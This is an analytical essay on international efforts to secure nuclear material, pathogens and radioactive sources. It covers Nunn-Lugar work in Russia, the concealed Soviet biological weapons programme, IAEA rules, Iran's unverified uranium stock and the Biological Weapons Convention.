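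Two other projects removed fissile material altogether. A fuel plant in eastern Kazakhstan held about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium left over from the Soviet period, more than twenty times the IAEA's significant quantity. In November 1994, after secret talks with the Kazakh government, an American team packed the uranium and flew it to Tennessee in an operation called Project Sapphire. In a much larger project, the United States agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia diluted the uranium until it was useless for weapons, and American power companies burned it as fuel. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Over two decades, the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity and earned Russia billions of dollars, whereas surplus anthrax has no comparable market.

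Most of the material stayed in Russia, where it needed better guarding. The US Department of Energy spent more than $1 billion over two decades to improve security there, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), an audit by GAO, the office that checks federal spending for Congress. The department's main effort covered 25 sites. American teams supplied fences, cameras, steel doors, badge systems, seals for containers and instruments to measure what was in them.

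Russia limited access to its weapons sites. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) gives the most useful snapshot of that access because it examined nuclear, biological and chemical sites in the same year.

| Type of site in Russia | Number in the American plans | Upgraded by the winter of 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval buildings with weapons-usable nuclear material | 110 | 85 |
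| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | 133 | 14 |
| Warhead sites of the Russian Navy | 36 | 33 |
| Biological sites with joint US-Russian projects | 49, not all needing upgrades | 2, against outsiders only |

The weapons complex, a network of ten closed cities, held most of the nuclear material, and Russia kept the Americans out of 74% of the buildings there. The Ministry of Atomic Energy signed an access agreement in 2001, but the following summer it used the agreement's terms to keep auditors out of two sites. By contrast, the Russian Navy had asked for American help with its warheads in 1998, and work at its sites went quickly.

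Plutonium can be counted equally well whoever owns it, so this cannot explain why the Russian Navy welcomed the Americans and the weapons complex did not. The most open and most secretive nuclear sites differed more in openness than the weapons complex and the biological institutes did. By 2007 the United States had improved security at 62 warhead sites, but GAO reported that year that two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material were still closed to the Americans.

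### Soviet bookkeeping

The Soviet Union counted its fissile material rather badly, which is not what one would expect if nuclear cooperation succeeded because governments can count such material. It protected the material mainly by watching people. Workers lived in closed cities under heavy surveillance and faced severe penalties for breaking the rules, so managers had little reason to measure whether any material was missing. Managers who had to meet production quotas even had a reason to keep an unrecorded reserve.

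This system worked while the police state was strong. Once the state weakened, a theft could go unnoticed because sites often had no measured inventory to check against. In 1996, experts told Congress that Russian nuclear and chemical sites had crumbling security and lacked accounting procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service.

American money helped build much of the missing system. The United States helped Russian sites measure their stocks and record them on computers, and helped the Russian government run a national system that collected the sites' reports. It also paid for work on the regulations and for training the people who would enforce them. Cooperation therefore began before many sites had reliable counts, and it helped produce them.

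Despite this, the physical explanation still holds in a weaker form. American officials could buy a working accounting system because quantities of plutonium and uranium are stable enough to track by weight. The same instruments would have been useless for a freezer full of cultures. But this stability only made accounting possible, and someone still had to want it and pay for it.

Outsiders never obtained a firm total for Russia's weapons-usable nuclear material. In 2003 the auditors put it at about 600 tonnes. The Department of Energy called that too low, although its own strategic plan used the same number. A 2013 study put the stock at at least 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium plus 120 tonnes of plutonium. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but it amounts to thousands of significant quantities. The joint work did not depend on knowing the total, because Americans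 needed access to a building only to see what it held and to check that the new equipment worked.

### The biological programme that Moscow hid

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. At about the same time, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet government decided to do essentially the opposite. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and became one of the three states that hold the treaty's official papers, while building a much larger programme than before.

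In the late 1980s, about 60,000 people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme at more than 50 sites. Five of the sites were military institutes. Most of the others belonged to civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences or Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government founded in 1973 and presented as a pharmaceutical enterprise.

Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, described the concealment in slides for the University of Maryland's CISSM research centre (2013). Each Biopreparat institute had layers of cover stories. The public was told that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work, and many of the staff were told that it was defending the country against biological attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the purpose was offensive, although one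 senior scientist later said that anybody with sense could tell. *Pravda* announced that the convention had taken effect but did not print the provisions that said what it banned.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry answered that such complaints were damaging the convention. As late as 1988 Moscow sent a senior health official abroad to repeat the claim about infected meat.

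Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leadership began to worry about being caught. The talks on banning chemical weapons were heading towards on-site inspections, and by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how quickly it could destroy its biological stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons. The military and Biopreparat asked for repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. According to Leitenberg, apart from the officials who ran the programme, only Gorbachev and three others knew its full extent.

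### Visits by Americans, Britons and Russians

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Western intelligence services had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but his account was detailed enough for George Bush and Margaret Thatcher to confront Gorbachev. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits that followed, described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

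In January 1991 an American and British team visited four institutes. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, the main centre for bacterial work, officials closed some laboratories, citing a quarantine that Kelly considered spurious. At Vector, technicians said they worked on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. The Soviets demanded visits in return. That December a Soviet team toured four American sites, saw the decaying remains of the programme Nixon had ended, and claimed the United States was keeping it in reserve.

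Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and in April he ordered it to end. In September the three governments issued a joint statement in which Russia agreed to admit visitors to any non-military biological site at any time, provided they respected commercial secrets. The statement also raised the prospect of access to military sites, under procedures still to be settled.

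The visitors went to four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, usually with about a day's notice. They had been to only one of them, Obolensk, before. The two sides disagreed almost immediately about what counted as a site. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up one of their four visits. The teams still found large production halls built to withstand attack and rooms intended for weapons-filling lines, all evidence of work since the treaty took effect. According to Kelly, this confirmed what Pasechnik had said but was not conclusive proof, and it could not show whether the programme had really stopped.

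The return visits did more damage. In February 1994 Russian inspectors asked to see two sites belonging to Pfizer, the American drug company. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business, but they alarmed the industry, and he considered its reaction one cause of the American decision in 2001 to reject a system of inspections for the convention. A month after the Pfizer visits, the same inspectors went to Evans Medical, a smaller British firm, which handled their requests comfortably with government advisers on hand.

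This was the risk that Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts, because inspectors were looking for weapons in an industry full of legitimate secrets. But Pfizer and Evans both admitted them. The institutes that stayed closed were military, and no company had secrets to lose there.

At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and the British described their past weapons programmes in confidence, but the Russians did not describe theirs. The Russians gave a presentation in October, but it fell well short of what the others expected. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules on definitions and procedure before anyone entered a military site, and they asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. Progress stopped after a meeting in October 1995. The last recorded step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not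 answer.

Of the two main accounts of this failure, Leitenberg's blames the Russian military, which by 1994 was reversing whatever the Foreign Ministry's negotiators agreed to. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the generals responsible but never did. Kelly agrees that Russia refused to tell the truth, but he also sees a lack of resolve on all three sides, since biological weapons were competing for attention with other disputes that looked easier to settle. The accounts are largely compatible, since the military's obstruction explains the deadlock and the unanswered letter suggests that Washington had stopped trying to break it. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book concludes that the situation remained "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because outsiders still did not know what went on inside the three military institutes.

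### What worked in biology

Other biological projects did better, particularly outside Russia. Kazakhstan had inherited a plant at Stepnogorsk that the Soviet Union had built to mass-produce anthrax if war came. The Kazakh government let the Americans see it, and from the late 1990s Nunn-Lugar paid to dismantle it. By 2003 the Pentagon had also signed agreements on biological security with Kazakhstan, Georgia and Uzbekistan and was completing one with Ukraine, but it had none with Russia.

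At least one of the upgrades was soon tested. In November 2002 police in Almaty arrested a man who had broken into an institute for dangerous diseases, apparently to steal samples. Tucker reported for the Arms Control Association that police caught the man before he got through the second layer of security, which the institute had recently strengthened with American help. A single case is weak evidence, but fences and alarms can stop this sort of theft.

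Another effort focused on the weapons scientists themselves. Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology (1999), describes scientists whose salaries of about $100 a month often went unpaid, and Iranian visitors who reportedly offered up to $5,000. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded by the United States, Russia, the European Union and Japan, paid former weapons scientists around $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research. It began with nuclear and missile experts and added biologists from 1994, but slowly, because their research could also be used for weapons and was hard to oversee. Some conservative members of Congress opposed any joint research on dangerous germs, since it could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Only 4% of the centre's projects in 1996 involved former bioweapons specialists, and by early 1999 biologists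 made up 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists it supported.

The feared exodus did not happen. Leitenberg counted about ten or twelve people who went to Iran, none of them from the four main Biopreparat institutes, and found no transfer of pathogens. How much the grants contributed is unclear, since Tucker also found that few Russian scientists wanted to leave their families and live abroad, even for much more money. Biologists made up about 6% of the centre's grant-holders, and their share of the grant money was far larger than biology's share of the money for physical security. A grant pays a scientist to stay in civilian work, and checking that the scientist is still there doesn't require counting cultures.

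### Guilt, diffuseness and the donor's priorities

The budgets appear to be strong evidence that cooperation was harder in biology. From 1992 to 2002 the United States committed $1.8 billion to security at Russian weapons sites. About 98% went to nuclear material and warheads, and about $14 million, less than 1%, to biological sites.

Part of that imbalance came from Washington. The Pentagon did not start securing Russian pathogens until 1998, and its officials told GAO that they had regarded the work as a lower priority. Some of the gap in spending, at least in the 1990s, therefore arose because American officials feared biological weapons less than nuclear ones. In 2002 the Bush administration suspended new biological projects for eight months because it would not certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements.

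Russian officials refused help even when the Americans offered it. The Ministry of Health gave the Americans no access to its five anti-plague institutes. American officials said the ministry feared that accepting security equipment would amount to admitting that the institutes had taken part in the weapons programme. Nuclear warhead sites did not raise this problem, because everyone already knew what they were for.

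Chemical weapons support the same reading. Russia's chemical stocks were military and highly dangerous, like the biological ones it had hidden, but it had declared 40,000 tonnes of them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors visited regularly. When the Pentagon began to improve security at two of the storage sites, it had good access, which its officials attributed to the declaration and the inspections.

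The strongest evidence that politics, rather than the nature of pathogens, limited biological cooperation comes from comparing Russia with Kazakhstan. Both countries inherited parts of the same programme, so if the nature of pathogens ruled out cooperation, it should have failed in both. But Kazakhstan cooperated, and its government could blame everything on Moscow. It was also a new state that wanted American support and had already given up its warheads and the uranium removed in Project Sapphire, so its dependence on Washington may have mattered as much as its freedom from blame.

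Diffuseness still limited what the money could buy. The Pentagon did not know how many places in Russia held dangerous pathogens. By the end of 2002 it had paid for new fences, sensors and guard posts at Vector and Obolensk, but had done nothing about theft by employees, which experts considered the greater danger. Tucker describes a Soviet scientist who, according to a colleague's memoir, stole a strain from the military institute in Sverdlovsk in 1984, when Soviet security was at its tightest, and took it to a new job. Better fences would not have prevented the theft. Analysis of the culture later exposed it, and senior officials reportedly covered it up.

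The diffuseness of biological technology also helped make the Soviet violation possible. For almost two decades, the Soviet Union used plants that could make vaccines or animal feed in peacetime to hide a weapons programme that employed 60,000 people. A nuclear programme of comparable size would have needed reactors, enrichment plants and test explosions, which other governments can detect. Moscow could lie about its biological programme because the technology offered cover and the treaty had no inspectors, and after 1991 the lie became the obstacle to cooperation. The physical and political explanations are therefore harder to separate than the comparison with Kazakhstan suggests. But the political obstacle could disappear without any change in the technology, as it did in Kazakhstan.

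The spread of biology through ordinary life also caused an administrative problem. Nine Russian ministries and academies controlled sites with dangerous pathogens, so the Americans had nobody who could sign for all of them. In 1999 Moscow rejected a draft agreement with the Ministry of Health on the grounds that one ministry could not make an exclusive deal with the Pentagon. The Americans ended up channelling their security work through the science centre, which had no experience of handling large construction contracts. A single ministry ran most of the nuclear sites that mattered, and although it often refused access, it had the authority to grant it for all the sites it ran.

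Still, the Russian military did accept foreign inspectors for other weapons. It gave up thousands of missiles and tanks under treaties with intrusive checks, and it let Americans monitor the gates of its missile plant at Votkinsk. Leitenberg treats the contrast with the biological programme as the puzzle of the Gorbachev years. His best answer is that the reformers reached that programme late, when Gorbachev was losing power and depended on the military and the KGB for information, and that Washington and London did not want to weaken him further.

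### The end of nuclear cooperation with Russia

Nuclear cooperation later ran into political trouble too. In 2010 GAO already doubted that Russia's leaders were committed to it. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2015 that many Russians had been satisfied with the help, but that some senior officials found it humiliating that American specialists learned state secrets while working at Russian military sites. In October 2012 Moscow announced that it would not extend the Nunn-Lugar agreement and offered a partnership of equals instead. The following February, the deputy foreign minister said that talks on a replacement were moving forward without any "breakthroughs" (Pfeifer, 2013, *Progress Made on Nunn-Lugar Replacement, Foreign Ministry Says*).

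The agreement expired in June 2013, and a narrower arrangement kept some of the nuclear security work going. Then Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions. In December 2014 Russia ended nearly all the remaining cooperation, although the Americans had expected to go on helping until January 2018. Starting with the 2015 budget, Congress barred most spending on new projects in Russia.

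Russia's uranium and plutonium were as easy to count in 2015 as in 2011, so if the physical explanation were enough, cooperation should have continued. Both governments also still feared nuclear terrorism, but cooperation collapsed anyway, and Russia boycotted the last nuclear security summit in 2016. The collapse fits the political explanation best. It also fits the part of the institutional explanation that says temporary programmes end when relations break down, since Nunn-Lugar depended on an agreement that either side could let lapse.

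The case is harder to interpret because Russia also needed less help by then. It was far richer than in 1992 and could pay its own guards, and the most urgent repairs were complete. A break in 1994 would have been much more dangerous, and both governments might have tried harder to avoid one. Nuclear trade also lasted longer than the assistance. The uranium purchase ran to its scheduled end six months after the Nunn-Lugar agreement expired, and American utilities continued to buy Russian reactor fuel for years after Russia annexed Crimea.

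Meanwhile the programme's biological side was growing. Biological work made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's request for threat reduction in 2016, and much of it was in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The whole programme now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The biological work grew even though biological material is harder to count than nuclear material, but it involved less input control than the nuclear work had. Much of the money went on detecting outbreaks, which partner governments wanted for their own reasons. The projects on Russia's borders also gave Moscow a new grievance. In the second half of 2013, Leitenberg noted, Russia renewed its false allegations of American biological weapons, this time directed at Georgia.

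The break left some work at Russian nuclear sites unfinished. At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of new fence, towers and sensors. At another, Russia stopped a $1 million project to move the guards closer to the material they were protecting. In their last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, American teams had found the sites generally better at maintaining their own security than a few years earlier, though many still scored badly on some measures. Experts interviewed for GAO's 2020 audit thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against intruders but was probably not doing enough about theft by its own staff. Americans no longer had access to the sites to check, and the Russian government had turned down the auditors' request for interviews.

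## Global rules for nuclear material and radioactive sources

Nunn-Lugar was a deal between two governments, and it ended when one of them withdrew. Most other countries with nuclear material never had such a deal and rely on a physical protection treaty, IAEA guidance and pledges leaders made at four summits. Far more countries have radioactive sources in their hospitals and factories, but governments have agreed only on a voluntary code for those sources. The IAEA is responsible for both sets of rules, so comparing them shows what happens to nuclear cooperation when the material is scattered.

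### The physical protection convention

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and took effect in 1987. It requires governments to make the theft of nuclear material a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. Its original protection rules applied only to civilian material being moved between countries.

Those rules become stricter as the amount of material rises, which makes sense only for a material whose danger depends on its weight. The top category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, well below the IAEA's significant quantities. If a shipment of that size is stored along the way, the store must have guards in close contact with a response force and admit only people vetted for trustworthiness.

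In July 2005 the members adopted an amendment that extends the duty of protection to civilian material in domestic use or storage, and to nuclear facilities. It also makes sabotage a crime and commits governments to help one another recover stolen material. Members must apply its twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". These include having an independent regulator and basing security on a current assessment of the threat. The amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of the members had ratified it, which took until May 2016. The United States, which had pressed for it, ratified only in 2015. Hardly any government objected in principle, so the delay suggests that nuclear theft was a low priority for many parliaments. More than 160 states have now joined the convention, and more than 130 have accepted the amendment.

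The IAEA fills in the detail with guidance that it first issued in the 1970s and last revised in 2011. It advises each government to decide what kind of attacker its sites must withstand, then to design and test their defences against that attacker. The guidance is not binding in itself, but the United States and some other suppliers write it into their nuclear trade agreements, which makes it binding on their customers. A government can also invite foreign experts to review its security. The IAEA has organised more than 100 of these visits since the mid-1990s, and the host decides whether to publish the results.

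No one can require a state to accept such a visit. Under the amended convention, responsibility for protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". Members send the IAEA their laws and meet at occasional review conferences. Rohlfing (2014), the president of NTI, complained that there were no common international standards, no body with a mandate to oversee security and no way to hold governments to account. The amendment has since taken effect, but it did not create an inspectorate.

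IAEA inspectors do visit many of the same buildings to count the material. An inspector can measure the plutonium in a store to the gram but has no mandate to report a hole in the fence. Governments accept foreign checks on the quantity of plutonium but refuse them on how it is guarded. Ease of counting cannot explain this difference, because the plutonium is equally easy to count in both cases. Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains it better. The layout of the alarms and the number of guards would help a thief or a hostile army, whereas the quantity of plutonium reveals much less. Demand for the two kinds of checks also differs, because governments worry more about a neighbour secretly building a bomb than about one with careless guards.

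Knopf (2012), in *Multilateral Cooperation on Nonproliferation*, borrows a distinction from the political scientist Arthur Stein. When governments only want to avoid the same bad outcome, a little coordination is enough, but other problems require them to collaborate more closely. Keeping bombs from terrorists seems to require closer collaboration, even though rival governments all want it, because the host government pays for guarding while the benefit goes to every country where a stolen bomb might end up. A government that sincerely fears nuclear terrorism may therefore spend less on security than its neighbours would like.

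### The summits and the countries that gave up their material

President Obama tried to overcome this by involving national leaders directly. He invited 47 governments to Washington in April 2010, and summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Leaders brought their own pledges, such as giving up a stock of uranium or ratifying the amendment, rather than negotiating a treaty. Smaller groups also made joint promises known as "gift baskets". In 2014, 35 governments promised to put the aims of the IAEA's guidance into their national rules and to accept regular reviews.

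The clearest result is that fewer countries now hold material that could be stolen. NTI counted 32 states with at least 1 kg of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium in 2012, and 25 in 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014), Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam had eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks. Only Uzbekistan followed by the 2016 count, bringing the number to 24. It had fallen to 22 by 2020 (NTI, 2020) and is still 22 in NTI's 2026 index.

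The summits deserve some of the credit, though the United States had been taking back uranium from research reactors for years before them. Knopf found that states' self-interest and American leadership explained most cooperation outside the main treaties, but that heavy-handed American leadership could backfire. Removing the uranium suited both sides. The host got rid of an expensive liability, and Washington often paid to transport the uranium and convert the reactor to a safer fuel. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), the summits also brought in extra money for the IAEA and other organisations while avoiding the paralysis common in those bodies.

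American help against smuggling spread more slowly. *U.S. Nonproliferation Programs* (Limage, 2017) reports that Washington had signed joint plans with 13 countries by 2017, but nine of them were former Soviet republics. Partners sometimes needed more than equipment. A police chief in one partner country said, "I can arrest these smugglers all day long, but our courts are corrupt."

Most of the countries that gave up their material had only research reactor fuel, so the fall from 32 countries to 22 removed many weak points but little of the world's total. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent researchers, put that total in the early 2020s at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium. The uranium figure could be wrong by 100 tonnes or more, mainly because Russia does not publish the size of its stock. The plutonium alone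 amounts to about 70,000 significant quantities.

### Military stocks, rivalry and war

Roughly four-fifths of this material belongs to military programmes, in warheads, naval fuel and reserves. The convention excludes material a state uses or keeps for military purposes. Summit communiqués said governments should secure their military stocks as well but set no rules for doing so.

Two of the five explanations fit this exclusion poorly. Military material is concentrated in a few countries, can be counted as easily as civilian material and includes the most dangerous items of all. Under both the input control argument and the argument from fear, we would expect it to have the tightest international rules, but there are hardly any. The political explanation fits well, since the states with the most to hide wrote the rules. The material may still be well guarded, because armies usually protect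 warheads better than universities protect research reactors. But outsiders have to take that on trust, apart from what the Americans saw in Russia.

Russia, which has more highly enriched uranium than any other country, stayed away from the 2016 summit. It had announced its decision in late 2014, when relations were collapsing over Ukraine, and objected that a limited group of states was trying to set the agenda for the IAEA and other organisations. Some lower-level contact survived. The United States and Russia had launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006 and still chaired it together in 2017, when it had 86 member countries and had held 70 joint activities. It trained officials to detect smuggled material and respond to attacks, which didn't require anyone to open a weapons site. Joint work against terrorists therefore outlasted American access to Russian sites,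 much as the argument from shared fear predicts. But the initiative suspended its work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Without summits, other governments lost interest too. A contact group of officials was supposed to continue the work, but NTI (2025) describes it as "moribund". NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 index, the first fall since the index began. Eight countries were adding to their stocks: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Roecker (2025) judged in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* that governments were paying less attention to nuclear security than at any time in decades. The September 2026 index found "significant backsliding" since the summits, with the countries that bear the most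 responsibility retreating and some others taking the lead.

NTI campaigns for stronger nuclear security and has changed its scoring with each edition, although it recalculates old scores to keep them comparable. Its index also relies on public information, so it measures laws and commitments better than how well sites are guarded. Still, politics seems to explain why governments' effort rose and then fell over this period, since the physics of plutonium did not change and the convention kept gaining members.

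The rules also have a gap in wartime. The physical protection convention does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict. The laws of war restrict attacks on nuclear power stations but have not prevented them. The 2026 index lists attacks on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates among the dangers to nuclear sites.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

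Until June 2025 the IAEA had a detailed account of Iran's highly enriched uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The United States joined the campaign, and in July Iran passed a law suspending its cooperation with the IAEA.

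Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. In a report of 1 September 2026, the agency said it could not determine the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By then inspectors had gone more than a year without their monthly checks.

The inspectors lost access to Iran in stages. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the sites that the bombing had spared, the head of the agency told its board (IAEA (2025)). A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed an outline agreement to end that war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's head expected inspections to go ahead. Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In the quarter before the board's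 November meeting, the inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on uranium that Russia enriched to 4.5%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

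By 2026 Iran had come to see inspection as a danger, although its uranium was as easy to count as it had been in 2025. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what the inspectors learned. Western governments call this stonewalling, and Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its options open. But an inspector's report on where the uranium is would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections reveal little about the rest of the country, but this offers little reassurance to a government that expects an attack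 on the nuclear sites themselves.

The IAEA itself carried on as the institutional explanation predicts. It kept inspectors ready and continued to report, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions there, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Two days after the November report, Iran's foreign ministry said that cooperation would not improve while the situation stayed as it was, but that Iran would meet its obligations as long as it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)).

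Uranium in a tunnel does not multiply, which still helps inspectors a little. If they return, they can weigh what is left and compare it with the earlier figure. The comparison may be inconclusive, because some of the stock may lie under rubble and an enrichment plant they have not visited could have added to it.

### Radioactive sources

A radioactive source is usually a small sealed capsule of radioactive material. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer and to irradiate blood before transfusions, and factories use them to sterilise equipment and to check welds for cracks. But someone could also build a dirty bomb, which uses conventional explosives to spread a source's contents over a city. Such an attack would probably kill few people immediately, but the cleanup and the public's fear could be very expensive.

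There are millions of radioactive sources, most of them weak. In 2002 the IAEA counted more than 10,000 radiotherapy units worldwide and warned that over 100 countries might have inadequate control of their sources. Poorly controlled sources are dangerous even without terrorists. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open without knowing what it was. Four people died, and the authorities had to check more than 100,000 others for contamination.

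The IAEA's governing board approved the current Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources in 2003, two years after the attacks of September 2001 had made dirty bombs a public worry. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by the harm they could do, and the code covers the three most dangerous. It asks governments to have an independent regulator, keep a national register of sources in the two most dangerous categories, and allow exports of those sources only to countries that can look after them. Later guidance covers sources no longer in use. Neither the code nor the guidance is binding, but about 150 governments have written to the IAEA to support the code. At the 2014 summit, 23 governments promised to secure all their sources in the most dangerous category within two years.

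The IAEA's trafficking database covers both fissile material and radioactive sources, and 145 countries report to it. From 1993 to 2025 it recorded 4,626 incidents, from smuggling to careless disposal, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA judged that 359 of them, nearly 8%, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use and that 68% probably were not. It could not tell for the other 24%. In 2024 there were 147 reports, and IAEA (2025) linked three of them to trafficking or malicious use.

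Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 of the incidents. Almost 55% of them happened during authorised transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of those transport cases, or roughly 240. In the past decade, the share in transport was nearly 70%. Many of these thieves wanted the vehicle. In December 2013, robbers in Mexico stole a lorry carrying an old hospital cobalt source, apparently without knowing what was in it.

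Fissile material appears in the database much more rarely. The IAEA has listed about a dozen confirmed trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and a few involving plutonium, mostly in gram quantities and mostly from the 1990s. In most cases nobody had noticed that the material was missing until the police found it, so the true number of thefts could be higher. The figures for radioactive sources depend on how well countries keep records, because a country with a good register reports every lost gauge while a country without one may report nothing.

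| | Fissile material | Radioactive sources |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | 22 countries with 1 kg or more | Hospitals, factories and laboratories in nearly every country |
| Rules on protection | Binding for civilian material in states that accept the amended convention | Voluntary code |
| Outside checks on protection | By invitation | By invitation |
| Outside checks on quantity | IAEA safeguards on civilian material in most countries | None, only national registers |
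| Treaty on terrorist use | Convention against nuclear terrorism (2005) | The same convention |
| Known losses since 1993 | Perhaps 15 confirmed trafficking cases, mostly grams | Most of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts |
| Worst plausible attack | Tens of thousands of deaths or more | Few immediate deaths, costly contamination |

### Diffuseness or lower stakes

The rules for radioactive sources could be weaker because the sources are scattered or because an attack using them would kill fewer people. Sources differ from plutonium in both respects, so we can't tell from the table which difference explains the weaker rules. However, the table shows that the gap is narrower than it seems when one compares the treaty on nuclear material with the code on sources. Criminal law is the same for both, and no outsider has a right to inspect the security of either.

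Diffuseness can mean having many holders or being hard to count. Radioactive sources have many holders but are easy to count. A capsule has a serial number, does not multiply and decays at a known rate, so a hospital can account for its sources more exactly than a reprocessing plant can for its plutonium. A national register, as recommended in the code, is therefore practical. Having an international agency visit every cancer clinic would be far less practical and would bring little benefit.

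Some evidence suggests that governments acted because the stakes were high. The code applies its strictest provisions to the two most dangerous categories of source and excludes the two least dangerous. Governments also strengthened it soon after September 2001, when they were more afraid but the sources were just as scattered as before. But the stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because a pathogen could kill far more people than a dirty bomb, yet the international rules on guarding pathogens are weaker still. Biology has no trafficking database and no equivalent of the letters that 150 governments have sent to the IAEA. Radioactive sources are easier to count than pathogens, and an agency with experience of radioactive material was ready to take them on. It is unclear from this case which of these two differences mattered more.

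A binding treaty is possible even when a material has many holders. Hospitals and pharmacies everywhere keep morphine, and a 1961 convention requires governments to license the trade in it and send regular figures to an international board. Governments could agree to a similar treaty requiring registers of dangerous radioactive sources. The lower stakes are therefore a better explanation for why they settled for a voluntary code, though the number of holders does explain why international inspectors don't count the sources themselves.

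## Attempts to inspect compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments spent most of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and by the spring of 2001 they had a complete draft. The United States rejected it that July, and serious talks did not resume until 2023. The office that serves the convention employs four people, none of whom carries out inspections, while the IAEA, which looks after the voluntary code on radioactive sources, employs about 2,500.

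### The treaty of 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let governments keep them. According to *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), forty-two states joined with reservations, many of them to keep the right to retaliate in kind. For decades afterwards, diplomats dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because armies valued chemical weapons more and would be slower to give them up.

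President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to end the American programme made a quick treaty attractive. US military officials doubted that biological weapons were much use on the battlefield or as a deterrent. Nixon reportedly told his staff, "We'll never use the damn germs", and said the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A government with this view has little to fear from a rival who cheats, and so little reason to insist on inspections. The United States had also given up its own weapons before the treaty, which therefore required almost no further concessions from it.

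The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in any case. Britain's draft would at least have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in August 1971 dropped that provision. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty that December by 110 votes to none.

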